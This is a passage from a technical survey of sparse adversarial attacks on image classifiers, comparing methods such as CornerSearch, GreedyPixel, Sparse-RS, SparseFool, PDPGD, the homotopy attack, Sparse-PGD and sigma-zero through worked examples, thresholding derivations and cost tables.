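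Otherwise, CornerSearch sorts the one-pixel changes by how far they raise a wrong class relative to the correct one. It makes a separate ranking for each wrong class and another for whichever wrong class is strongest. It then combines k changes, drawing each from the top N in a ranking with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

where i is the position in the ranking. With N = 100, the top change has a 1.99% chance at each draw and the hundredth has 0.01%. The attack tests a fixed number of such combinations for each ranking, starting at k = 2 and raising k until something works or k reaches a maximum.

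Croce and Hein considered repeating the one-pixel search after every change, but rejected this because it would take too much computation and be too vulnerable to a bad early choice. CornerSearch instead starts every combination from the original image, so one poor draw doesn't affect the next, and a graphics processor can test combinations in large batches. Its weakness is that a pixel must have a noticeable effect on its own to rank highly enough to enter a combination.

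*GreedyPixel* also tries eight colours per pixel, but it builds up a single perturbation gradually. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed it mainly for an attacker who can query the target model and has a surrogate, a substitute model whose gradients are available. The attack computes the surrogate's gradient on the clean image, sums its absolute values over each pixel's three channels, and sorts the pixels by the total. An attacker with full access can use the target model's gradient instead.

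GreedyPixel then works down the list. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of −ε and +ε in the three channels, where ε is the largest allowed change, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the target model's loss. The loss therefore never rises, even if the surrogate's ranking is poor. With no limit on ε, the candidates become extreme colours.

The pseudocode recomputes the pixel order at regular intervals, but always from the original image, so the order never changes. Changing the first ten pixels may make another pixel much more useful, but that pixel keeps its original rank. The ranking also ignores how far each pixel's value can still change. This matters little when ε is small, but when pixels may take any colour, one with a large derivative may already be at its limit in the direction the derivative points.

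### When the best single pixel is the wrong one

A small example shows how a greedy choice can go wrong. Take three black pixels A, B and C in a greyscale image, with brightnesses a, b and c that an attacker can raise from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier's margin is

m = 1 − 0.4a − 0.1b − 0.1c − 2 · max(0, b + c − 1.5)

The label flips when m falls below zero. The last term does nothing unless B and C are both bright.

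| Pixels turned white | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B or C | 0.9 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | −0.2 |
| A, B and C | −0.6 |

With a budget of two pixels, the only solution is B and C. A greedy attack starts with A, because it lowers the margin four times as much as either of the others. It then adds B or C, which uses up the budget and leaves the margin at 0.5. Searching over pairs, as JSMA does, would not help here, because JSMA only adds up the first derivatives of the two pixels. B and C each have a derivative of −0.1 at the start, and the sum doesn't capture their combined effect.

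CornerSearch can find the solution by luck. If its list contains just these three changes, with A first, the chance of drawing B and C in two draws is 2 × 3/9 × 1/9, or about 7%. At least one of thirty attempts would succeed about 90% of the time.

Without a budget, a greedy attack adds the third pixel and flips the label, but it has changed three pixels when two were enough. GreedyPixel would stop once the label flips. Even if it continued, it would not restore A, because it keeps only changes that lower the loss, and restoring A would raise the margin from −0.6 to −0.2.

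If B and C had no effect on their own, GreedyPixel would do worse. It would accept A, reject B and C because neither lowers the loss, and repeat these decisions on every later pass. Wang and colleagues write that repeated passes often come close to the global optimum, but the example shows that this is not guaranteed. They also state that after one full pass, no single-pixel change can lower the loss further. This holds only if the pass accepted no changes, because each accepted change can alter the effect of pixels the attack tested earlier.

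Trained networks may rarely behave this badly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found a correlation of 0.95–1.00, at the states its search visited, between the effect of a swap and the summed effects of its addition and removal. This does not directly test two additions made together.

### Removing pixels that turn out to be spare

*Greedy Fool*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, divides the attack into two stages. The increasing stage adds pixels until the model makes an error. The reducing stage then discards as many pixels as possible, which deals with the third pixel in the example.

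In the increasing stage, the attack computes a new gradient at the current image and weights it by how well each pixel would hide a change. It selects the pixel with the highest weighted gradient, or several pixels per step when the permitted change per pixel is small. It then adjusts all the selected pixels along the gradient, so a pixel's colour can keep changing after it is selected, whereas JSMA and VFGA set each feature once.

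The weights come from a distortion map, which estimates how visible a change to each pixel would be. A generator network produces the map, and a second network learns to distinguish clean images from images with random noise added. The generator learns to block noise where the second network would detect it, and a penalty stops it from blocking noise everywhere. The 30% of pixels where changes would be most visible get a weight of zero, so the attack never selects them. The 25% where changes would be least visible get full weight, and the weight falls linearly in between. This restriction makes the changes harder to see, but it can exclude the pixels that would flip the label fastest.

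The reducing stage starts with the pixel that changed least. GreedyFool restores that pixel and tests whether the remaining perturbation, rescaled to a range of sizes, still causes an error. If so, it keeps the smallest size that works. If not, it marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next. In the example, restoring A leaves B and C with a margin of −0.2, so the image is still misclassified and A stays restored. Restoring B or C would bring back the correct label, so both stay perturbed.

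A removal step can only find solutions within the set of pixels already chosen, and the result depends on the order of removal. Suppose that changing pixels B and C is enough to cause an error, and so is changing D, E and F. If an attack has changed all five and restores B first, D, E and F still cause the error. The attack then restores C as well and ends with three changed pixels, and it cannot return to the two-pixel solution.

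### Sparse-RS and random swaps

Sparse-RS keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and exchanges some of them for others. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, built it on random search, an old method of optimisation without derivatives. For a budget of k pixels, the attack works like this:

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random corner of the colour cube.
2. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
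3. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
4. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap if the loss is lower than before, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin. A version that counts features instead of pixels treats the image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels.

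The number of swapped pixels shrinks on a preset schedule. In the version that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* adopts, it starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points. With k = 20, a swap replaces 16 pixels at first, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Croce and colleagues compare this to reducing the step size in gradient methods, because large moves make fast progress early and small ones refine a nearly finished solution.

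This is a local search because each candidate modifies the current perturbation. It is greedy because it never moves to a worse state. The standard name for a greedy local search is hill climbing. CornerSearch also draws pixels at random, but its draws don't build on each other, so it isn't a local search in this sense.

Sparse-RS needs no gradient because it only compares loss values. Every swap leaves exactly k changed pixels with valid colours, so the image stays within the sparsity limit. A gradient method would have to take a step and then project the result back within the limit.

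A swap can repair the two-pixel failure in the example. Starting from A and B, replacing A with a white C lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.2, so the search accepts it. A random one-pixel swap can drop either of two pixels and add the remaining one in either of two colours, so it finds this repair with probability 1/4. Sparse-RS always uses its full pixel budget, which helps because a search that perturbed only A could swap it only for B or C, and would reject both because they raise the margin from 0.6 to 0.9.

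A search that swaps one pixel at a time can also get stuck. For example, a fourth pixel, D, might have the same effect as A, and the search might have selected A and D, with a margin of 0.2. Replacing either with B or C raises the margin to 0.5, so the search rejects every one-pixel swap. To reach B and C, it must replace both pixels at once, which it can do only early in the schedule, when swaps are large.

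### What each step costs

The table gives the cost in forward-pass units for a colour image, not counting the training of GreedyFool's distortion map.

| Attack | One step | Units per step | Effect of a larger image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Changes the best pair of features | 5, plus the search over pairs | Pairs grow with the square of the number of features, from 4.7 million on CIFAR-10 to 11.3 billion on ImageNet |
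| VFGA | Changes one feature | 23 | No extra candidates per step |
| CornerSearch | Tests one pixel in the first phase | 8 | The first phase takes 8,192 passes on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on ImageNet |
| GreedyPixel | Tests one pixel | 8 | A full pass takes the same totals as CornerSearch's first phase |
| GreedyFool | Adds a pixel, or tests a removal | 3 to add, up to 255 to test a removal | Removal cost grows with the number of selected pixels |
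| Sparse-RS | Tests one swap | 1 | The cost is constant, but there are more pixels to choose from |

A pass through the network also takes longer on a larger image, which affects every attack.

JSMA needs only two gradients per step, one for the target score and one for the sum of the others, so the search over pixel pairs limits its speed. Dong and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests because it was too slow. The 23 units for VFGA are 3 for the gradient and 20 for the candidates, which fit in one batch.

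CornerSearch must finish its first phase before it can try any combination. The number of queries in its second phase depends on the number of rankings and combinations, not directly on the number of pixels. Croce and colleagues allowed it 600,000 queries per ImageNet image, compared with 10,000 for the other black-box attacks. In the worst case, a full pass of GreedyPixel takes as many queries as CornerSearch's first phase, but GreedyPixel can stop as soon as the label changes. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with no limit on ε, it used 318 queries on average, enough to test about 40 pixels.

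In GreedyFool's reducing stage, each removal may require a test at every size from 1 to 255. If the first stage selected 40 pixels, the reducing stage may need up to 10,200 forward passes, though the tests for one pixel can run as a batch.

A Sparse-RS proposal is less likely to be useful on a larger image. A one-pixel swap selects a given pixel and colour about once in 8,000 tries with 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, but only about once in 400,000 with 50 changed pixels on ImageNet. The attack is still practical because many different pixels usually help.

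### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Some black-box attackers see only the predicted label, not scores. They can't rank single pixels by their effect, because changing one pixel almost never changes the label. Label-only sparse attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies and restore as much of the original as they can.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack, which adds random black and white pixels until the label changes. It then goes through the changed pixels, restoring each one if the image remains misclassified, and repeats these passes until it can restore no more. Testing each pixel takes one query, so a pass over 10,000 changed pixels takes 10,000 queries.

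SparseEvo reduces the number of tests with an evolutionary search over binary masks, which mark the changes to keep. *SegPAR* (2026) discusses how to adapt both methods to segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. Success against these models is a matter of degree, so the attack accepts a removal only if a measure of success stays at or above a set threshold.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) treats restoration as a scheduling problem. At the start, most changes are unnecessary, so restoring them in large groups saves queries. Later, almost every large group contains a change needed for the misclassification, so smaller groups work better. RLGPA therefore sets the group size in proportion to the number of features still changed. If all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image differ from the original, its standard group has 7 features. Once 500 or fewer remain changed, it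 tests them one at a time.

A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, chooses among seven combinations of group size and testing order. One order starts with the smallest changes, and another forms random groups and starts with those whose average change is largest. The third, called Memory, uses the results of earlier tests on the same image. A restored feature never changes again, so the remaining features have only failures on record, and Memory in effect favours those with the fewest. After each choice, the attack tests up to 32 groups with one query each, keeps every restoration that preserves the error, and forms new groups.

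In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, RLGPA changed a median of 0.85% of the features, compared with 1.81% for SparseEvo and 22% for Pointwise. With 1,000 queries, SparseEvo changed fewer features than RLGPA, 2.1% compared with 8.7%.

The regrouping contributes more clearly to these results than the learned schedule. Keeping the groups fixed raised the median number of changed features from 24.5 to 128. Always using Memory at the standard group size raised it only to 25.5, a difference well within noise. Learned group sizes were also no better than fixed or random ones.

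The network learns something that carries over between images. On 20 images kept out of training, the median number of changed features fell from 165 with an untrained network to 23 after training on 40 others. Much of what it learned may be a preference for Memory, which an attacker could write as a fixed rule.

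## Optimisation-based attacks on individual pixels

Many optimisation-based attacks minimise an objective of the form

F(x + δ) + λ · P(δ)

where F is a loss that falls as the model gets closer to an error, P is a penalty that favours sparse perturbations, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacks differ mainly in how they get round the l0 norm's lack of a usable gradient.

### Replacing the l0 norm with the l1 norm

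The l1 norm is the simplest substitute. Its slope is the same for an entry of 0.01 as for an entry of 0.5, so the penalty keeps shrinking small entries until they reach zero. The squared l2 norm has a slope of only 0.02 for an entry of 0.01, so minimising it tends to leave many tiny changes.

EAD, the elastic-net attack, uses both norms. It minimises

c · F(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where c is the weight on misclassification and β is the weight on sparsity. Its optimiser, FISTA, takes a gradient step on the smooth terms and then handles the l1 term by shrinking every entry. The best c differs from image to image, so EAD repeats the whole optimisation for several values in a binary search. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, allowed nine values with 10,000 iterations each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or up to 90,000 iterations per image.

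The three-pixel classifier that trapped a greedy search shows what an l1 penalty can do. Its margin was

m = 1 − 0.4a − 0.1b − 0.1c − 2 · max(0, b + c − 1.5)

where a, b and c are now the brightnesses of pixels A, B and C. Only B and C could flip the label within a budget of two. Suppose an attack minimises max(m, 0) plus 0.05 times the l1 norm, in small steps. It brightens all three pixels, because each lowers the margin by at least 0.1 per unit of brightness, which is more than the penalty. Once b + c passes 1.5, B and C each lower the margin by 2.1 per unit, compared with 0.4 for A. The attack can then save on the penalty by darkening A and slightly brightening B and C. It ends with B and C at about 0.95 and A back at zero.

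The result depends on the penalty weight. With a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the attack never starts to brighten B and C, because their initial effect is only 0.1. It changes only A, and the classifier still labels the image correctly.

SparseFool, which has no such weight, uses an older attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) and treats the boundary around that point as flat. Modas and colleagues justify this by the low average curvature of the boundaries they studied. With a flat boundary, the smallest l1 perturbation is easy to find. SparseFool changes the feature with the strongest effect until the label should flip. If the feature reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the next strongest. If the classifier's label still hasn't changed at the end, SparseFool computes a new flat boundary from the current image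 and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the margin is 0.8 and the flat approximation gives these effects:

| Feature | Effect on the margin per unit | Room to change | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

SparseFool changes P by 0.3 and Q by 0.2, for an l1 norm of 0.5. Changing R alone by 0.89 would also reach the boundary. That solution changes only one feature but has a larger l1 norm, so minimising the l1 norm gives the less sparse solution even when the boundary is flat.

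An attack should account for the limits on each feature when it calculates the perturbation, as the clipping test on VGG-16 showed. If it ignored them here, it would change only P, by 0.4, and clipping that change to 0.3 would leave a margin of 0.2. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) identifies ignoring the limits as the flaw in the l1 version of DeepFool. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found a similar weakness in attacks with an l1 budget, which worked better once the projection accounted for the budget and the colour range together.

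The real boundary curves, so the flat approximation can fall short of it. SparseFool has a parameter that places the flat boundary further from the image, which makes misclassification more likely but can require more changes. Matyasko and Chau raised this parameter from 1 to 5 so that the attack always succeeded. SparseFool does not limit the number of pixels it changes, and Zhong and Liu report that its performance drops drastically if the tester cuts its perturbations to fit a pixel budget.

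### Discarding the smallest changes

PGD₀, which Croce and Hein introduced alongside CornerSearch, enforces the pixel budget directly. It takes a gradient step on the whole image and then projects the result back to k changed pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) describes the projection as keeping the k pixels whose changes have the most energy, which is the sum of the squared changes in a pixel's channels.

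This projection can prevent the set of perturbed pixels from changing. Suppose k = 2, the attack has changed two pixels by 0.5 and 0.4, and one step moves a pixel by at most 0.1. A third pixel rises from 0 to 0.1, ranks last, and is reset to 0. This repeats at each step, so the third pixel can't enter the set unless one of the other changes shrinks enough, even if the gradient consistently points towards changing it. Larger steps make it easier for new pixels to enter but are less precise. Zhong and Liu describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in local maxima of the loss.

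The FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) attack also projects after each gradient step, but it adjusts its budget of allowed changes as it runs, lowering it when the model makes an error and raising it when the model is right. Cinà and colleagues note that FMN needs no special starting point and takes little compute per step, but that it was designed for several norms and not adapted specifically to the l0 norm.

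Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack starts from a dense solution found by their l2 attack, which minimises the squared l2 norm of the perturbation plus a weighted misclassification loss. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel, fixes the least useful pixels at their original values, and runs the l2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the l2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example.

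Ranking pixels by the product of change and derivative can give a different order from ranking them by the size of the change alone. A pixel that changed by 0.5 where the derivative is 0.1 scores 0.05, while one that changed by 0.2 where the derivative is 1 scores 0.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack would remove the first pixel, and PGD₀ would keep it. Rerunning the l2 attack also adjusts the remaining pixels to compensate for the removal, which testing each removal on its own would miss. But the attack can't change a pixel again once it has fixed it at its original value, and every round requires another full optimisation. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) likewise trims a dense perturbation point by point, for both separate pixels and patches.

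The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class. It then follows the decision boundary towards the original image while reducing the chosen norm of the perturbation. The attack can fail if it doesn't find a suitable starting image, and its steps are slow because each one solves a small optimisation problem.

### Soft and hard thresholding

PGD₀ and FMN decide how many entries to keep. A penalty instead implies a threshold, which follows from a short calculation.

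Let δᵏ be the current perturbation, and suppose that the gradient of F changes by at most L per unit of distance. F then never rises above this quadratic bound:

F(δᵏ) + ∇F(δᵏ) · (δ − δᵏ) + (L/2)‖δ − δᵏ‖²

The attack minimises the bound plus the penalty λP(δ). Completing the square shows that this is the same as minimising

(L/2)‖δ − s‖² + λP(δ), where s = δᵏ − ∇F(δᵏ)/L

So s is the result of an ordinary gradient step, and the attack looks for a perturbation that is close to s but has a low penalty. This second step is the proximal operator. When P is a sum over entries, each entry uᵢ has its own small problem:

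minimise ½(uᵢ − sᵢ)² + (λ/L) · p(uᵢ)

**The l1 penalty.** Here p(u) = |u|. For a positive u, the derivative is u − s + λ/L, which is zero at u = s − λ/L. If that value is negative, the best choice is u = 0. Negative entries work the same way, so the rule is

u = sign(s) · max(|s| − λ/L, 0)

This is soft thresholding. With λ/L = 0.1, an entry of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

**The l0 penalty.** Here p(u) is 0 if u = 0 and 1 otherwise. There are only two sensible choices. Setting u to zero costs s²/2, and leaving it at s costs λ/L. The rule is therefore to keep the entry unchanged if

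|s| > √(2λ/L)

and otherwise set it to zero. This is hard thresholding. With λ/L = 0.1, the threshold is √0.2, or about 0.447. The entry of 0.3 becomes 0, because removing it costs 0.045 and keeping it costs 0.1. The entry of 0.5 stays at 0.5, because removing it would cost 0.125.

Soft thresholding weakens every change, including those that cause the misclassification, so an attack may need to change extra pixels to compensate. Hard thresholding leaves large changes intact but makes it difficult to add new pixels, because an unchanged feature must cross the whole threshold in one gradient step. If it falls short, it returns to zero, as in PGD₀. Much of the design of later attacks addresses this problem.

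### PDPGD

Matyasko and Chau built PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) to avoid EAD's repeated optimisations. It alternates gradient steps with proximal steps and adjusts the balance between loss and sparsity during a single run. While the model still classifies the image correctly, PDPGD raises the weight on misclassification. Once the model misclassifies the image, PDPGD lowers that weight, which raises the proximal threshold relative to the gradient steps and sets more entries of the perturbation to zero.

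Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation using the logistic loss log(1 + eᵐ), which is smooth everywhere, and the other chooses the weights based on whether the label has actually changed. In their experiments, a run took 500 iterations, with another 500 to refine the best perturbation from several starting points.

PDPGD can use any penalty with a proximal operator that is easy to compute. Matyasko and Chau give the hard-thresholding version for the l0 norm and also try the l1 norm and two penalties in between, based on the powers |δᵢ|^(1/2) and |δᵢ|^(2/3). For colour images, they can count whole pixels by resetting all three channels of a pixel when the largest change among them is below the threshold. The hard-thresholding version sets the smallest components exactly to zero, although Cinà and colleagues criticise PDPGD for relying on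 relaxations that don't.

### GSA and the SCAD penalty

*Fast adversarial attacks to deep neural networks through gradual sparsification* (Amini, Heshmati and Ghaemmaghami, 2024) introduced the Gradual Sparse Attack (GSA). The paper describes GSA as starting with a dense attack and gradually making it sparse through proximal steps and a penalty method, which penalises violations of a condition instead of strictly enforcing it. Starting dense avoids the problem of bringing unchanged pixels into the attack, because every pixel has already been changed before GSA begins to remove any changes.

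GSA comes in l1, l0 and SCAD versions. SCAD stands for smoothly clipped absolute deviation, a penalty that statisticians first used in regression. *Approximate message passing for nonconvex sparse regularization with stability and asymptotic analysis* (2017) gives it in three pieces:

- λ|u| for |u| ≤ λ
- −(u² − 2aλ|u| + λ²) / (2(a − 1)) for λ < |u| ≤ aλ
- (a + 1)λ²/2 for |u| > aλ

The penalty is the l1 penalty for small entries and constant for large ones, as under the l0 norm, with a middle piece that joins the two smoothly. The parameter a, which is greater than 2 here, sets where the penalty stops rising.

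The same calculation as before gives the proximal step. With L = 1, it applies soft thresholding to entries up to 2λ and leaves those above aλ unchanged. A positive entry between these limits becomes ((a − 1)s − aλ)/(a − 2). The table compares the three rules for λ = 0.1, with a = 4 for SCAD.

| Rule | Entry of 0.15 | Entry of 0.3 | Entry of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding (l1) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
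| SCAD | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Hard thresholding (l0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning* (2016) points to the same advantage in dictionary learning, where SCAD avoids the bias that soft thresholding introduces into large entries. In an attack, SCAD therefore preserves strong changes while still shrinking weak ones gradually.

SCAD's drawback is that it is not convex. *A Bilevel Neurodynamic Approach for Distributed SCAD-Regularized Sparse Least Squares* (2026) notes that the problem can have several local minima even when the loss is ordinary least squares. A neural network's loss adds more local minima, so the result can depend on where the attack starts and how quickly it removes entries.

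### The homotopy attack

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, go in the opposite direction. Their attack starts with a penalty so large that no pixel changes, and lowers it until the model makes an error. Solving a series of related problems, each starting from the previous solution, is called homotopy or continuation. If λ/L falls from 0.1 to 0.04, for example, the hard threshold falls from 0.447 to 0.283, so an entry of 0.3 now survives.

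The attack keeps the exact l0 norm and also limits each change to ±ε, with ε = 0.05 in the experiments. These limits alter the thresholding rule. Let s be the proposed change and c its value after clipping to the legal range. The attack sets the feature to c if

s² − (c − s)² > 2λ/L

and to zero otherwise. With λ/L = 0.1, a proposed change of 0.5 would normally survive. If the feature can move by only 0.1, the left side is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, which is less than 0.2, so the attack drops it. The rule therefore judges a feature by what it can actually contribute, which plain hard thresholding followed by clipping would not do.

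A full run goes as follows:

1. Raise λ until a single proximal step leaves the image unchanged. Then lower it until a step changes something, and multiply the result by a constant to get the starting weight.
2. Run a series of accelerated proximal steps at this weight.
3. After each step, keep at most r + v changed features, where r is the number at the start of the round and v is a fixed allowance.
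4. If the model is still right, lower λ and start a new round from the current perturbation.
5. Stop at the first success.

The accelerated steps come from the nmAPG algorithm. Before each proximal step, it moves a little further in the direction of the previous change, which usually speeds up progress. On an uneven loss surface, this extra movement can lead to a worse point, so the algorithm checks the result and corrects it if the objective hasn't fallen enough. It finds the step size by trial because L is unknown for a real network.

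The limit in step 3 is necessary because a slightly lower λ can allow many more features to change at once. If 40 features are changed at the start of a round and v = 10, at most 50 can be changed at the end. The attack keeps the features with the largest changes, so this part of it is close to greedy, though it can still swap features within the limit.

Zhu and colleagues also address another failure, in which the attack selects many features but changes them only slightly. If the average change per selected feature falls below a set fraction of ε, the attack temporarily reduces v and takes ordinary gradient steps on the selected features alone, with most of the weight on misclassification. Suppose ε = 0.05, the fraction is 0.8, and 50 features have a total change of 1.5. The average is 0.03, below the threshold of 0.04, so the attack increases the changes to these features before it adds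 many more.

An ablation study suggests that lowering λ is not what makes the attack work. The figures are the average numbers of features changed in targeted attacks.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| nmAPG with a binary search for λ | 283 | 13,582 |
| Decreasing λ only | 223 | 16,343 |
| Full homotopy attack | 168 | 2,889 |

On ImageNet, decreasing λ alone did worse than a binary search. The large improvement came from the limit on new features and the extra push, but the study removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

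In the full targeted CIFAR-10 experiment, changed features moved by about 0.048 on average, close to the limit of 0.05. An l1 penalty discourages such large changes because it grows with the size of each change. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that replacing the l0 norm with the l1 norm may not be the best choice for sparse attacks.

### Reweighted l1

Reweighted l1 is a method from signal processing that keeps soft thresholding but gives each entry its own penalty. After each round, it sets

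wᵢ = 1 / (|δᵢ| + e)

where e is a small constant, and the next round minimises F(x + δ) + λ Σ wᵢ|δᵢ|. A small entry therefore gets a larger penalty next time, and a large entry gets a smaller one.

For example, take λ/L = 0.1 and e = 0.1, and suppose that a gradient step produces changes of 0.2 and 1. In the first round, both weights are 1, and soft thresholding reduces the changes to 0.1 and 0.9. The new weights are 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/1 = 1, so the thresholds become 0.5 and 0.1. If the next gradient step produces 0.2 and 1 again, the results are 0 and 0.9, so the small change is removed and the large one stays the same as in the first round.

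An entry that has reached zero gets a weight of 10 and a threshold of 1, which equals the full brightness range. It can rarely become nonzero again, so an early mistake can become permanent.

No well-known sparse attack appears to use these weights. The l1 terms in EAD and SparseFool weight all entries equally. *Non-Lipschitz Attack* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the closest method, NLA, which penalises Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ with p between 0 and 1 and shrinks the support as it runs. For p = ½, the slope of this penalty is 2.5 at an entry of 0.04 and 0.625 at 0.64, so the penalty pushes small entries towards zero more strongly, much as reweighting does. PDPGD's fractional powers and SCAD have a similar effect. In all three cases, the effect comes from the shape of the penalty, and no weights are recalculated between rounds.

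### SAPF and the binary mask

The attacks so far use one number per feature to express both whether it changes and by how much. Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, separate the two. In their attack, SAPF, the perturbation is

δ = r ⊙ G

where r holds the magnitudes, G is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attack minimises the squared l2 norm of δ plus a weighted loss, under the condition that G contains exactly k ones. The mask has one entry for each colour value, so k limits features, although the paper calls them pixels.

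Gradient descent can't move a mask entry from 0 to 1 without passing through values in between. Fan and colleagues therefore replace the binary condition with two continuous ones. Every entry must lie between 0 and 1, and the mask must satisfy

‖G − ½‖² = N/4

where N is the number of entries. Within the allowed range, an entry adds at most ¼ to the left side, and it adds ¼ only at 0 or 1. The total can reach N/4 only if every entry is binary.

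SAPF handles these conditions with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which makes a separate copy of the variable for each difficult condition, updates the copies in turn, and penalises differences between them. One copy of the mask stays in the range from 0 to 1, and another stays on the sphere that the equation describes. SAPF updates the mask itself by gradient descent on the attack's loss plus the penalty for differing from the copies.

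Suppose a mask with two entries is currently (0.7, 0.4). The first copy is also (0.7, 0.4), because both values are in range. The nearest point on the sphere is about (1.13, 0.18), so the second copy pulls the first entry up and the second entry down. ADMM also keeps a running total of each disagreement, called a multiplier. With a penalty of 1, the pull on the first entry starts at 0.43, and if the entry hasn't moved by the next round, the multiplier doubles the pull to 0.86. The pull keeps growing until the copies agree, and they can agree only on a binary mask.

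SAPF alternates between improving the magnitudes for a fixed mask and improving the mask for fixed magnitudes. In the experiments, each of these two updates took 2,000 gradient steps, with up to ten rounds and up to six values of the loss weight. The total is up to 240,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class. The advantage is that the attack starts with every feature selected, so it can assess each one before fixing the mask.

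At least two papers used ADMM for attacks before Fan and colleagues did. *An ADMM Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied it to the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, and *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) used it to change groups of pixels.

### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD (sPGD) also separates the mask from the colours, but it replaces ADMM with an update that needs much less computation. Zhong and Liu give every pixel a continuous score. A sigmoid function turns the scores into values between 0 and 1, and the attack sets the k highest to 1 and the rest to 0. This binary mask determines which pixels change, and a separate array p holds the proposed colour changes for the whole image.

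Each iteration updates both the colour changes and the scores to increase the classifier's loss. The attack moves the colour changes by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in a dense attack, and clips them to valid colours. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful derivative, so the attack updates the scores as if the mask were the sigmoid value itself. A pixel's score then rises or falls according to the product of its gradient and its proposed colour change, the same product that Carlini and Wagner's attack uses for pruning.

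The two versions of sPGD differ in how they update the colours:

- **Projected gradient.** The attack multiplies the gradient by the binary mask, so only the k selected pixels change colour. These updates match the image that the model actually sees.
- **Unprojected gradient.** The attack multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid values, so every pixel's proposed colour changes, including those that the mask currently hides.

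Because sigmoid values are always positive and the colour update uses only signs, the multiplication in the unprojected version has no effect on that update. The update is therefore a dense attack step calculated at a sparse image. This lets a pixel outside the mask develop a useful colour over many iterations before it enters, which PGD₀ doesn't allow. However, the gradient for such a pixel describes a small change from its original colour, and the proposed colour may be far from the original. Zhong and Liu find that the versions complement each other, with the projected one better at refining a promising support and the unprojected one better at exploring others.

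The mask can still get stuck, because it changes only when the order of the scores changes. With k = 1, for example, scores of 2 and 1 select the first pixel, and so do scores of 1.6 and 1.5. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the attack hasn't succeeded, sPGD replaces all the scores with random ones but keeps the colours. This restart in the middle of a run gives the attack a way to escape a stuck mask, which a purely greedy rule would lack.

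### σ-zero

σ-zero replaces the l0 norm with a smooth function that nearly counts the changed features:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a large change. Cinà and colleagues set σ to 0.001, which gives these values:

| Size of the change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
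| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

The smooth count has almost no gradient for large changes, so the attack doesn't weaken them as an l1 penalty would. But the gradient also vanishes near zero, so gradient descent leaves many tiny changes behind. In an ablation study, the smooth count without further steps led the attack to change every feature slightly. Heshmati and colleagues use another smooth count, Σ(1 − exp(−δᵢ²/(2σ²))), in ATOS, an attack designed mainly for groups of pixels, and this count also flattens out near zero.

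After each gradient step, σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. For each image, τ starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01η when the model misclassifies the image, and falls by the same amount when the model is right, where η is the current step size. τ therefore moves by 0.01 per iteration at the start, when η = 1, and by 0.001 once η has fallen to 0.1.

While the model classifies the image correctly, the loss is the margin plus 1, and its gradient pushes the image towards misclassification. Once the model misclassifies the image, the loss and its gradient are zero, so only the smooth count affects the next step. σ-zero therefore needs no weight such as c or λ, and it runs the optimisation only once. It keeps the sparsest successful perturbation from the whole run, because later thresholding may remove too much and restore the correct label.

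The attack scales each gradient so that its largest component is 1. The first step can therefore move a feature across its whole brightness range, which is enough to pass the threshold τ of 0.3 and enter the support. By the time the step size η is 0.1, an unchanged feature can move by at most 0.1 in one step, so it can enter only if τ has dropped below 0.1. This makes the support easiest to change early in the run, and later iterations mostly refine it.

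### What convergence guarantees

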